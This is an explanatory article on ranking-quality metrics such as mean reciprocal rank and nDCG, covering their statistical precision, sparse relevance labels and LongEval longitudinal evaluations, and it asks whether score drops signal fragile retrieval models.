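# Drops in ranking quality as an early warning of fragile models

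## What do ranking metrics measure, and what makes a ranking model fragile?

A ranking model orders items by their likely relevance to a request. Search engines and recommender systems depend on ranking models, as does retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model bases its answer on documents retrieved by a search. Engineers score the order with metrics, and mean reciprocal rank is among the simplest. A fragile model tends to lose a lot of ranking quality under changes that a dependable model would withstand. A drop in the score can be a sign of fragility, but it can also come from chance, gaps in the data used to compute the score, or a collection that has become harder to search.

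### The parts of a ranking system

A search starts from a query, the words a user types or speaks, and a collection of documents, which on the web runs to billions of pages. The most accurate models are too slow to examine them all, so most systems work in two steps, as *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes. First, a fast retrieval step picks a small set of candidate documents. Then a slower model, the reranker, puts them in their final order.

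The first step may use BM25, a classical formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. It may also use a dense retriever, a model that turns queries and documents into vectors (lists of numbers) and returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Engineers can compute the document vectors in advance, which makes the method fast, but the model never processes the query and document together. Rerankers usually do process them together. According to *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026), the dominant design is the cross-encoder, which takes in the query and one document as a single text and outputs a relevance score for the pair. Large language models now rerank documents too, and *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) counts them among the best rerankers.

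A reranker only reorders the documents it receives. If the first step misses the one useful document, the reranker cannot recover it, so a poor final score may come from either step. A poor ranking can also harm the answers in retrieval-augmented generation, where the user may never see the ranked list. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (2025) stresses that these answers depend on the top-ranked documents. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) examines this use in medicine.

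Scoring a ranking requires relevance labels, which record how relevant an item is to a query. Human assessors assign these labels, or engineers derive them from clicks or a language model's judgments. A label can be a yes or no, or a grade on a scale.

Relevance labels are assessors' opinions, and assessors often disagree. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a book-length survey, gives 60% as the commonly cited overlap between two assessors' judgments, with studies ranging from about 30% to more than 70%. A system's score can change considerably when one assessor's labels replace another's, but the order of several systems from best to worst hardly changes, with rank correlations between the orders under different assessors' labels consistently above 0.9. Tracking a single score over time therefore requires fixed labels, because a new assessor can cause the same drop as a worse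 model.

### The metrics and what they leave out

Most of the evidence on fragile rankers rests on a few formulas.

- Reciprocal rank = 1 ÷ (position of the first relevant item), or 0 if no relevant item appears above the cutoff.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) = the sum of the reciprocal ranks ÷ the number of queries. MRR@10 looks only at the top ten items.
- Recall@k = (relevant items in the top k) ÷ (all relevant items in the collection).
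- DCG@10 = the sum, over positions i from 1 to 10, of (2^grade − 1) ÷ log₂(i + 1).
- nDCG@10 = DCG@10 ÷ the DCG@10 of the best possible order, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

Reciprocal rank suits tasks in which one good answer is enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used it to score question-answering systems, and NIST's *QA Track Scoring Metric* gives a question with no correct response a score of 0. The score depends only on the position of the first relevant item, not on how relevant that item is or what appears below it. Recall accounts for every relevant item but not for order within the top k, so engineers mostly use it for the first retrieval step, where a reranker will change the order anyway. nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) accounts for both degree of relevance and position. The logarithm in its denominator discounts items further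 down the list, on the assumption that users lose interest as they read.

The same change in a ranking can affect some metrics much more than others. Suppose a query has two relevant documents in the whole collection, one with grade 2 and one with grade 1. The best order puts the grade-2 document first and has a DCG of 3 + 0.63 = 3.63. If a model swaps the two, the DCG becomes 1 + 1.89 = 2.89 and nDCG@10 falls to 0.80, while the reciprocal rank and recall@10 both stay at 1. If the grade-2 document then drops out of the top ten and the other stays first, nDCG@10 falls to 0.28 and recall@10 to 0.5. The reciprocal rank is still 1, so an operator who watched only MRR would miss both changes.

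(Some software puts the grade itself in the numerator in place of 2^grade − 1. The versions agree for yes-or-no labels and differ for graded ones, so a change of evaluation software can shift nDCG on its own.)

All these formulas can mislead monitoring because nobody can label every document for every query, and standard evaluation programs count unlabeled documents as not relevant. A new model that finds good documents no assessor has seen can therefore score worse than the old one. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* recommends checking what share of the top k results have labels. If 80% of the top ten have none, at most two can count as relevant, however good the other eight are.

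Averages also hide which queries fail, so two models with the same MRR may do badly on quite different queries. How far chance alone can move the average is a separate question.

### A worked example and the drop rate

Five queries go to a search engine, first as their authors meant them and then with typing errors.

| Query | First relevant item, original | Reciprocal rank | First relevant item, with typing errors | Reciprocal rank |
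|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.1 |
| E | none in top ten | 0 | none in top ten | 0 |
| MRR@10 | | 0.55 | | 0.42 |

The score falls by 0.13. The drop rate is this loss divided by the original score, 0.13 ÷ 0.55, or about 24%. Most of the loss comes from query B, which slipped by one place. Query D slipped by six places but contributed less than a third as much as query B. Query E contributed nothing because it had already failed.

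In January 2019, BERT, a language model from Google, raised the best MRR@10 on MS MARCO, a standard collection of Bing queries, from 0.281 to 0.359. BM25 scored 0.165. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* describes gains of that size from one model as rare, so a loss of 0.13 would be serious over a large set of queries, though it would mean little over five.

The drop rate comes from *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which subtracts the old score from the new one and divides by the old one, so a 24% loss appears in its tables as −24%. Researchers still measure drops relative to the original score, as *Hypencoder Revisited* (2026) does when it compares each model's score on altered queries with its score on clean ones. Dividing by the original score makes strong and weak models comparable, but it also hides how good they were to begin with, so a weak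 model can have a low drop rate. In the 2021 tests, a one-character typing error lowered BERT's MRR (with a cutoff of 100) by 27.6%, and that of DSSM, an older neural ranker, by only 0.8%. BERT still scored 0.203 with the errors, while DSSM scored 0.122 without them.

### Three senses of robustness

Wu and colleagues argue that robustness, the opposite of fragility, covers several properties that a single test cannot capture, and they distinguish three.

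**Variation between queries.** The variance of the metric over all test queries measures how unevenly a model performs on queries that resemble its training queries. Wu and colleagues use average precision, which is higher when all relevant documents are ranked near the top. They divide each query's score by the model's mean before taking the variance, so that models of different quality can be compared. Among the eleven rankers they tested, BERT and ColBERT (a BERT-based model that compares query and document word by word) had the lowest variance, and rankers with higher mean quality tended to have lower variance (correlation −0.99).

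Part of that correlation is probably arithmetic. If every query scored either 0 or 1, and a share p scored 1, the normalised variance would be (1 − p) ÷ p, which shrinks as the mean rises, regardless of the model. The same study also reports the share of queries with no relevant document in the top ten, which is easier to interpret. On MS MARCO, where each query has one labelled document, it was 56% for BM25, 43% for BERT and 38% for ColBERT. ColBERT's MRR@10 of 0.35 was therefore an average of the 38% of queries that scored zero and the 62% that mostly did fairly well. These models predate 2021, but the point about averages applies to newer models too.

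Performance on unfamiliar data is the mean of the ranking metric over queries, documents and labels from a distribution other than the training one. Wu and colleagues divide unfamiliar data into new types of query on the same documents and new document collections.

**Resistance to manipulation** is the mean of the metric after the query or the documents have been altered. For altered queries, Wu and colleagues report the drop rate. For documents whose authors have rewritten them to climb the ranking, they measure instability by the share of queries whose top document changes and the share of document pairs that swap places. These two measures don't need relevance labels, but they also don't measure harm. In the collection used for this test, 1,113 of 1,279 documents were relevant, so one relevant document could often replace another at the top with no loss to the user.

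Liu and colleagues kept the same three senses of robustness in 2024 and added a threshold. A model is robust to within a tolerance δ if its scores on the new and original test sets differ by no more than δ. For variation between queries, the variance must stay below δ. Because the definition uses the absolute difference, a large improvement would also violate it, whereas a monitor would count only losses. The definition doesn't specify δ, so which models pass depends on the value chosen.

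Researchers draw the borders between these senses differently. Wu and colleagues class an innocent typing error as an attack on the query. Liu and colleagues call only malicious changes to documents adversarial, and mention queries of varying quality in the category of unfamiliar data. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) sorts earlier research into two lines, generalisation across domains and stability under disturbance, and puts both typing errors and attacks in the second. "Probe" is the neutral word for a test input that an evaluator alters or chooses to see how the ranking responds.

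Robustness of one kind only loosely predicts robustness of another, so a good result on a new collection is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested whether robustness could be predicted from the size of the model and of its training data. Robustness to word-substitution attacks followed the same general trend as robustness to unfamiliar data, but it fluctuated so much that no scaling law fitted it until the models had trained on adversarial examples.

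### What can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the queries, documents or relevance judgments used to build a model and those now in use. Its effect on a score depends on which of these has changed.

Queries shift when people ask about new subjects or phrase their requests differently. Wu and colleagues simulated this by training models on one type of question, such as those about places, and testing them on another, such as those that call for a number. The documents and their old labels remain valid, but the new queries need their own labels.

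Missing labels are also a problem when the documents change, as when a model trained on web pages has to search news articles. New documents enter the ranking without labels and the evaluation program counts them as irrelevant, so the score falls even if the ranking serves users better.

A document's relevance to a query can change even when both texts stay the same. A page with last year's tax rates still matches a search for the current rates, but it is now the wrong answer. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues treat this shift as a separate class, though it may be the most awkward one to monitor, because a model that keeps returning the old page still gets a perfect score against last year's labels. Relevance judgments can also shift when nothing in the world has changed, because a new assessor may apply a different standard. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* describes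 a long-running debate over whether documents on brown bears should count as relevant to a test query about attacks by black bears.

### The early-warning claim

Evaluators can obtain a drop from three comparisons, which differ in how much they hold constant.

When an evaluator compares this month's score with an earlier one, the queries, documents, labels and model may all have changed. A reference set keeps the queries, documents and labels fixed.

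A comparison between original and altered inputs changes only the query or a few documents, and keeps the model, the labels and the other documents fixed. Each query serves as its own control, which makes this the cleanest of the comparisons. It assumes that the alteration doesn't change what the user needs. That assumption is safe for a typing error but less safe for one of the probes in *Hypencoder Revisited*, which deletes a fifth of the query's words. If a deleted word was essential to the user's need, a different ranking isn't a fault in the model.

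A model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar data are hard to compare because one test set may simply be harder. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* calls comparing scores from different test collections "entirely meaningless" for this reason. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data. ColBERT scored 0.325 on numerical questions after training on numerical questions and 0.227 after training on questions about places, a drop of 30%. An operator with a single model in service cannot easily do the same and needs another way to measure difficulty.

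The early-warning claim goes further than any of these measurements. A measured drop must appear before a failure that matters, while there is still time to retrain the model, repair the index or withdraw a release. Failures must also be more frequent after a drop than without one, by enough to justify the false alarms. Finally, the failure must be defined independently of the metric, for example as users abandoning their searches, a medical answer that relies on the wrong document, or an attacker's page ranking first, because using one low score to predict another would make the claim circular.

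Fragility would connect a drop in ranking quality to a later failure. It is a tendency to fail under strain, so a fragile model can score well for months if nothing strains it. A probe applies strain early, under conditions the evaluator chooses. The warning is useful only if the probe resembles the strain the model eventually meets and a dependable model loses clearly less quality under the same probe. The definitions from Wu and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues do not refer to time, so researchers need records of both drops and failures to test whether a drop today predicts a failure later.

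## How precise a signal is mean reciprocal rank?

MRR is more sensitive to changes at the top of a ranking than to changes lower down. A query's score falls by 0.5 when its first relevant item drops from rank 1 to rank 2, but by only 0.1 when that item drops from rank 5 to rank 10. One query with the first kind of drop therefore lowers the average as much as five queries with the second.

Over 1,000 queries, a drop of 0.01 in mean reciprocal rank is a total loss of 10 points of reciprocal rank. That could come from 20 queries whose first relevant item slipped from rank 1 to rank 2, or from 100 queries where it slipped from rank 5 to rank 10. The average falls by the same amount in both cases, but counting queries by the rank of their first relevant item would tell them apart.

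MRR depends only on the rank of the first relevant item, so it is a poor fit for tasks in which a user needs several items together. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) adapts the metric to one such task, in which people check a claim by reading evidence sentence by sentence. Its modified MRR measures how early in the ranking they have read a minimal set of sentences that settles the claim.

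Documents with equal scores add a smaller uncertainty. Suppose two documents share the top score and only one is relevant. Software that sorts them arbitrarily will report a reciprocal rank of either 1 or 0.5. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) gives a formula for the expected value over all possible orders of the tied documents, which here is 0.75. Without such a formula, a new sorting routine could change MRR even if the model stayed the same.

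### The standard error

MRR is an average over a sample of queries, and another sample would give a somewhat different value. The standard error measures how different. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reciprocal rank from query to query. If the n queries are independent draws from the same population, the variance of their sum is nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ² ÷ n. Taking the square root gives:

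- Standard error of MRR = σ ÷ √n
- 95% interval = MRR ± 1.96 × σ ÷ √n

The table uses σ = 0.4. Its last column shows what share of queries would have to drop from rank 1 to rank 2, with no gains elsewhere, to lower MRR by half the width of the interval.

| Queries | Standard error | 95% interval, either way | Equivalent share of slips from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.111 | 22% |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 11% |
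| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 7,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 2% |

Halving the interval takes four times as many queries. The standard deviation (σ) of 0.4 is a reasonable assumption. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, and for ColBERT on MS MARCO, an MRR@10 of 0.35 with 38% of queries at zero implies a σ between roughly 0.30 and 0.45. An operator can compute the real value from the per-query scores.

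The standard error measures how much MRR would vary across different samples of queries, not across repeated runs on the same sample. If the model, documents and labels are fixed, running the same 1,000 queries twice gives exactly the same MRR. A fall of 0.005 on a reference set is therefore a real change on those queries, but it may not extend to queries outside the set.

When an operator draws a fresh sample of 1,000 queries each month, both months carry the error, and the 95% interval for the difference between them widens to about 0.035 either way. (Running both versions of a model on the same queries usually narrows it, because hard queries tend to be hard for both.)

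The formula's weak point is its assumption that queries are independent. *Likert or Not* (2025) calls this a standard modelling assumption in information retrieval research, but real query logs contain many near-copies of the same question. If 1,000 queries came in groups of five that always succeeded or failed together, they would carry only as much information as 200 independent queries, and the correct interval would be more than twice as wide as the one the formula gives.

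*Likert or Not* estimates its intervals with the bootstrap, which needs no formula for the variance. The program draws many new sets of queries from the original set, with repeats allowed, and computes each set's average. The spread of these averages gives the interval. The method still assumes that queries are independent, and it is unreliable when there are few. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) measured how often such intervals contained the true score. On queries from the Deep Learning track of TREC, NIST's series of retrieval evaluations, the bootstrap needed at least 40 labelled queries to reach the intended 95%. On Robust04, an older news collection, 100 queries were almost enough. Methods that add labels from a language model needed about 30.

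In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) bootstrapped the public ranking of systems on that collection. With 5,793 queries, the best system for ranking whole documents stayed first in 91.2% of 1,000 trials and never fell below third. On 45 held-out queries with the same kind of labels, its position varied much more, and on average it came fourth by MRR. The smaller sample explains the wider spread, but it may not explain the whole change in position, because the 45 queries were not a random subset.

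### Ties between good rankings

A large sample does not help with queries where the metric can't detect a difference between rankings. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) argues that reciprocal rank separates good systems poorly because so many of their rankings tie. The metric has at most one value for each position in the list, and rankings tie whenever their first relevant item is in the same position, wherever the other relevant items are.

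If m of the n documents in a collection are relevant, the chance that a random ranking ties with one whose first relevant document is at position p is C(n − p, m − 1) ÷ C(n, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At p = 1 this simplifies to m ÷ n, so with 100 relevant documents among 50,000, the chance of a tie is 0.2%. Real systems tie far more often because they are all built to put a relevant document first. In the 2021 Deep Learning track for documents, Diaz found that 81% of the comparisons between two systems' rankings for the same query were ties.

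His remedy is lexicographic precision. It compares the positions of the highest-ranked relevant items in the two rankings and prefers the ranking whose item is higher. If they tie, it compares the second-highest relevant items, then the third, until the positions differ. Suppose one ranking has relevant items at positions 1, 2 and 9 and another has them at 1, 6 and 7. Both have a reciprocal rank of 1, but lexicographic precision prefers the first because its second relevant item is at position 2 rather than 6. The third items, at positions 9 and 7, don't affect the result.

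Diaz turns these preferences into numbers in two ways so that they can be averaged over queries. The reciprocal version takes the difference between the reciprocals of the two ranks at the deciding step, here 1/2 − 1/6 = 0.33. The sign version counts every preference as +1 or −1. If two rankings have different reciprocal ranks on a query, both versions score the one with the higher reciprocal rank as better.

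Diaz compared the methods on 15 sets of TREC results and three recommender datasets. For five of these 18, the table shows the share of system pairs that differ significantly under Tukey's HSD, a test that corrects for multiple comparisons.

| Benchmark | Ties, reciprocal rank | Ties, lexicographic | Significant pairs, reciprocal rank | Significant pairs, reciprocal version | Significant pairs, sign version |
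|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004 (news) | 44.2% | 0.4% | 23.6% | 27.4% | 27.3% |
| Web 2014 | 41.9% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Deep Learning 2021, documents | 80.8% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| Deep Learning 2020, passages | 50.3% | 2.6% | 28.4% | 37.5% | 40.9% |
| BeerAdvocate (recommender) | 45.7% | 41.7% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 96.2% |

In Diaz's results, the reciprocal version separated more pairs under this test than plain reciprocal rank did on 15 of the 18 benchmarks, but usually only a few percentage points more. The sign version did worse than plain reciprocal rank on six, five of them web tracks. These results are more mixed than his statement that both versions beat reciprocal rank, often by a very large margin. Breaking nearly all the ties still left most pairs in the 2021 document track unseparated, probably because the track had only 57 queries.

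Ties may be even more common between two releases of the same model, which probably resemble each other more than two research teams' systems do. In one check, Diaz hid the top relevant item in each ranking and used the remaining relevant items to predict which ranking had placed it higher. The prediction was right for 84% to 93% of the rankings in the TREC data and 59% to 79% in the recommender data. Differences among the lower relevant items, which MRR ignores, therefore tend to accompany differences in the position of the first. But Diaz compared different systems at one point in time, so his results don't show that the lower positions deteriorate first.

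nDCG uses more of the ranking than MRR does, but it runs into the same trouble with strong systems. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, scored 14 current rerankers on two groups of datasets, NanoBEIR (649 queries from 13 small datasets) and BRIGHT (1,366 queries that demand reasoning). They counted the queries on which nDCG@10 saturated (all the rerankers scored 1), floored (all scored 0) or compressed the scores (at least half of the reranker pairs tied). One of these happened on 45.6% of NanoBEIR queries and 30.7% of BRIGHT queries. On an average NanoBEIR dataset, nDCG@10 found a significant difference between only 34.1% of the reranker pairs. The researchers all worked at Cohere, a company that sells two of the 14 rerankers, and they propose a metric of their own as the replacement.

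Flooring is worse than saturation for an alarm based on drops, because a score of 0 can't fall any further and so adds nothing to the warning. A score of 1 can still fall, but only if an item with a lower label overtakes one with a higher label. If the model replaces an excellent answer with a mediocre one that has the same label, the score stays at 1.

### Missing labels

The labels in MS MARCO's passage collection, the source of most published MRR figures, are very sparse, although the discussion so far has treated labels as complete. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, report that 94% of the collection's nearly 7,000 development queries have a single known relevant passage, and that none has more than four. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) explains that an assessor saw a few passages from a baseline search system and marked the relevant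 ones, leaving the rest of the collection unlabelled.

With one label per query, a better model can score much lower because it finds an unlabelled passage. Suppose the old model puts the labelled passage first. A new model finds a better passage that no assessor has seen and puts it first, moving the labelled passage to second place. The reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5. If this happens on 5% of queries and nothing else changes, MRR falls by 0.025, although the ranking has improved on every query that changed. More queries make this error harder to spot. Over 1,000 queries, the fall is at the edge of the 95% interval, and over 7,000 it looks like a clear deterioration.

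Arabzadeh and her colleagues suspected that this was already happening. They asked crowdworkers to choose between a modern neural ranker's top result and the labelled passage for nearly every development query. The results supported their concern that MS MARCO may no longer detect real improvements.

More recent work by Schmidt and colleagues found the same effect. On the TREC Deep Learning queries, ungraded passages filled 8.9% of the top-ten places for zerank-2, a reranker from the company ZeroEntropy, compared with 3.7% to 5.4% for nine systems that nDCG ranked above it. The gap between zerank-2 and the leading system wasn't statistically significant, so the example is not decisive. But in 66 comparisons where nDCG ranked a rival higher and the new metric ranked a ZeroEntropy reranker higher, graders who didn't know which system produced the results chose the ZeroEntropy reranker 78.8%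 of the time.

The positive labels contain mistakes as well. In the same study's main set of human grades, people judged that 37.5% of the documents with a positive label were not useful, and that 27.8% of those without one were useful. A model's score drops when it stops ranking first a document that was wrongly given a positive label.

*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) studies conversational systems that should decline to answer when the search finds nothing useful. It examines false misses, cases in which the labels record a miss although the retrieved text contains the answer. For one strong retriever, 14% of false misses rested on a near-copy of a labelled document and 13% on another chunk of the same page. This complicates monitoring because routine changes, such as cutting pages into different chunks or crawling a mirror site, can add many unlabelled copies of good answers to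 the index. On a dataset that records rejected passages, only 1 of a dense retriever's 109 false misses rested entirely on passages that an annotator had seen and rejected.

Careful labelling can keep missing labels rare. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level search over text and images, had annotators look for similar queries and label documents across them. A manual check of 120 top-ranked documents in each of two groups of tasks then found missing labels for 2.5% and 3.3% of the documents. The share of queries affected could be higher. If missing labels were spread at random at a rate of 2.5%, about one query in five would have at least one in its top ten.

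Sparse labels also prevent lexicographic precision from breaking ties, since it is identical to reciprocal rank when a query has only one labelled item. Diaz makes this point and asks for better labelling. Labelling more documents for the reference set would make the score less biased and provide relevant items below the first to compare.

### The dispute over averaging

Some researchers object to averaging reciprocal ranks at all. In 2017, Norbert Fuhr listed the practice among common mistakes, and in 2020 Tetsuya Sakai replied that it was legitimate. The argument has continued, with Fuhr, Marco Ferrante and Nicola Ferro on one side and Alistair Moffat on the other.

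The objection to averaging reciprocal ranks comes from measurement theory. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) argue in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* that an average requires an interval scale, whose possible values must be evenly spaced. With a cutoff of three, reciprocal rank can be 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, which are unevenly spaced. They propose replacing each score with its place in the ordered list of possible scores, so the four values become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. When they did this for seven metrics, including reciprocal rank, it changed on average about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

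Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, defends averaging reciprocal ranks with an example about pay. If a university pays its four grades of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week, the average salary of a group of professors is meaningful, even though the steps are uneven and an "average professor" makes no sense. Moffat argues that the choice of metric should be justified by what users value. Reciprocal rank suits users for whom a first relevant item at rank d is worth 1/d as much as one at rank 1, while evenly spaced scores suit users with different preferences. He doesn't much like the metric, though, and calls it "a relatively blunt instrument".

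In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) had already rejected an earlier version of the salary example. They hold that a good reason for choosing the numbers does not create an interval scale. They want conclusions that stay true under every permitted change of scale, as "the mean temperature is lower in Paris than in Rome" stays true when Celsius is changed to Fahrenheit.

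Craswell and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that there is no basis for treating MRR as an interval scale, but they think equal steps on the scale should reflect equal differences as users perceive them, which only user studies could establish. To test how much the issue matters in practice, they split the MS MARCO queries into random halves 100 times and checked whether both halves led to the same conclusion about each pair of systems. The halves agreed for 91% to 93% of pairs with mean reciprocal ranks, depending on the significance test, but for only 80% to 81% with medians, which are allowed on an ordinal scale.

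The advantage of the mean is smaller than it looks. Outright contradictions, in which a different system scored higher in each half and the difference was significant in at least one half, were slightly rarer with medians (2.7% to 3.9%) than with means (3.7% to 5.9%). With medians, more pairs fell into an intermediate class, for instance because the difference was significant in only one half. The test also measures consistency, and a metric can consistently give scores that users would dispute.

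The choice of scale can determine whether a single system's score rises or falls over time. Suppose two queries had their first relevant item at ranks 1 and 6 last month, and both have it at rank 2 now. MRR falls from 0.58 to 0.50. If scores instead decrease evenly from 1 at rank 1 to 0.1 at rank 10, the average rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Whether the system has got worse depends on how much more users value the top position, which cannot be determined from the ranking data.

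Such reversals can happen only when some queries improve while others get worse. In the earlier example with typing errors, no query improved, so the score falls on either scale. The drop rate is 24% with reciprocal ranks and 19% with even steps. Most of the loss in MRR comes from query B, which slipped from 1 to 2, while most of the loss on the even scale comes from query D, which slipped from 4 to 10. Whether the loss is large enough to set off an alarm with a fixed threshold therefore depends on the scale, even when the score falls on both.

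To check whether the direction of a change in ranking quality depends on the scoring rule, an operator can compute, for each k from 1 to 10, the share of queries with a relevant item in the top k. If at least one of the ten shares has fallen and none has risen, the average score has fallen under every rule that gives a higher position a higher score. If some shares have risen and others have fallen, the direction depends on the rule, and a drop in MRR alone is weak evidence that the ranking has become worse.

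## Does a falling score over time mean the model is getting worse?

Even when fewer queries have a relevant item at every cutoff, the model may not be the cause. A model that nobody retrains gives the same query and document the same score next year as today, so a fall in its average ranking quality must come from new documents, new queries, new labels or a fault in the surrounding software. Some of these changes expose a weakness in the model, as when people start searching for a term that came into use after its training. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, call this kind of loss "silent degradation". Other changes make the search harder for every system, and retraining may not help much.

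### Snapshots of live search services

Much of the evidence comes from LongEval, a series of shared evaluations that began in 2023 at CLEF, a European forum for testing search systems. The organisers take snapshots of a live search service at successive dates, and each research team runs the same system on every snapshot and submits the results. The web collection comes from Qwant, a French search engine. According to LongEval, the queries come from Qwant's logs and the documents include the pages Qwant displayed for them. A click model produces the labels by estimating from users' clicks how attractive each result was and converting the estimate into a grade of 0, 1 or 2.

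Documents, queries and labels all change from one snapshot to the next. Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2023), in *Evaluating Temporal Persistence Using Replicability Measures*, compared the snapshots from June, July and September 2022. The collection shrank from 1.57 million documents in June to 1.08 million in September. Across all three months, 1.01 million web addresses stayed in the collection, though the text at an address could change. The queries changed much more. The snapshots contain 753, 860 and 910 queries, and only 124 appear in all three.

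The labels are also sparse. An average query has 14 labelled documents, about one of them highly relevant, so clicks on a single page can largely determine the query's score. Clicks also depend on what the search engine displays. If Qwant changed its ranking, users would click on different pages, and the scores of every system tested against those clicks could change.

Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025) report in *LongEval at CLEF 2025* that LongEval scores rose on average in the 2023 edition, fell in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025. In the 2025 web task, an unchanged BM25 system had an nDCG@10 of 0.282 in March 2023, 0.293 in May and 0.254 in August. The August score was 10% lower than March's and 13% lower than May's, while May's was 4% higher than March's. The organisers conclude that the choice of reference point matters a great deal.

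The 2025 edition added a second collection, from CORE, a search service for scientific papers. One team's BM25 system scored 0.102 on the snapshot from late 2024 and 0.292 on the one from January 2025. The two scores come from different queries (99 and 492, respectively), documents and clicks, so the 186% increase doesn't mean the formula improved.

### Comparison with a pivot

A pivot is an unchanged reference system, usually BM25, that an evaluator runs on the same data as the system being tested. If the data become harder, both scores should fall, so the evaluator can check whether the system's score fell more than the pivot's. *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) compares one measure that uses no pivot with two that do. In the formulas, S and P are the average scores of the system and the pivot, and 1 and 2 are the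 dates.

- Relative change = (S₁ − S₂) ÷ S₁
- Delta relative improvement = (S₁ − P₁) ÷ P₁ − (S₂ − P₂) ÷ P₂
- Effect ratio = (S₂ − P₂) ÷ (S₁ − P₁)

The relative change is the drop rate applied to two dates, so a positive value means a loss. The delta relative improvement compares the system's percentage lead over the pivot at the two dates. It is 0 if the lead stays the same and positive if the lead falls. The effect ratio compares the leads in points rather than per cent, and a value of 1 means the lead is unchanged.

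Comparing a model with a pivot, or baseline system, can reveal a loss that the raw score doesn't show. Keller and his colleagues tested monoT5, a neural reranker, on the 124 shared queries. Its score on bpref, a metric that ignores unlabelled documents, was 0.337 in both June and September 2022. The score of the pivot, BM25, rose from 0.314 to 0.324, so the data had apparently become easier and monoT5 hadn't benefited. Its lead over BM25 shrank, with a delta relative improvement of 0.034 and an effect ratio of 0.55.

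A clearer case comes from the 2025 web task, where one baseline moved pages up the ranking if users had clicked on them for the same query in earlier months. Its nDCG@10 fell 29% between March and August, from 0.529 to 0.374, while BM25's fell 10%. Its lead over BM25 shrank from 88% to 47%. Cancellieri and colleagues report a delta of 0.402 and an effect ratio of 0.484 for the baseline, so both pivot measures show a large loss. This may be because old clicks become less useful as pages and queries change. The baseline was still the second-best system in August, so a large loss doesn't make a system a poor choice.

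The two pivot measures make different assumptions about how harder data affect scores. If harder data multiply every system's score by the same factor c, where c is below 1, the percentage lead stays the same, because (cS − cP) ÷ cP = (S − P) ÷ P, and the delta is 0. But the effect ratio equals c, so it falls below 1 even though the system and the pivot lost the same proportion of their scores. If harder data instead subtract the same number of points from every score, the lead in points stays the same and the effect ratio is 1. But for a system that leads the pivot, the percentage lead grows because P is smaller, so the delta turns negative. When the two measures disagree, their different assumptions may be the only reason.

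The effect ratio also becomes unstable when the first lead is tiny. In the 2024 study, the dense retriever E5 had an effect ratio of 17.4 for precision at 10, the share of the top ten results that are relevant. E5 scored 0.096 against BM25's 0.095 in June, and 0.123 against 0.110 in September. Dividing the September lead of 0.013 by 17.4 puts the June lead at about 0.0007. That is roughly one extra relevant document among the 1,240 top-ten results for 124 queries, so a single click could have changed the ratio greatly.

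A system can have a large effect ratio even when it scores below the baseline. One 2025 web system started slightly below BM25 and finished well below it, and its effect ratio was 24.2 because the second difference was about 24 times the first. The ratio should be reported with both differences, and it is best ignored when the first difference is within sampling error.

Sampling error was large in the 2024 study. Keller and colleagues compared five systems' June scores with their July and September scores on three metrics, and the smallest p-value across the 30 comparisons was 0.111. They used an unpaired test even though the queries were the same, and a paired test might have detected more.

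### The fall in LongEval-Sci 2026

The largest recent fall comes from the 2026 edition's scientific task, which covers three periods in 2025. In *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, Wu and Yang (2026) report the official nDCG@10 scores of two baselines and of their own systems. The labels come from click-through rates. The last two columns compare the first and third periods.

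| System | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov | Relative change | Delta relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, titles and abstracts (pivot) | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 48.1% | 0 |
| Qwen3 dense retriever | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 | 45.2% | −0.047 |
| BM25, full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 44.5% | −0.071 |
| BM25, full text and dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 36.8% | −0.230 |

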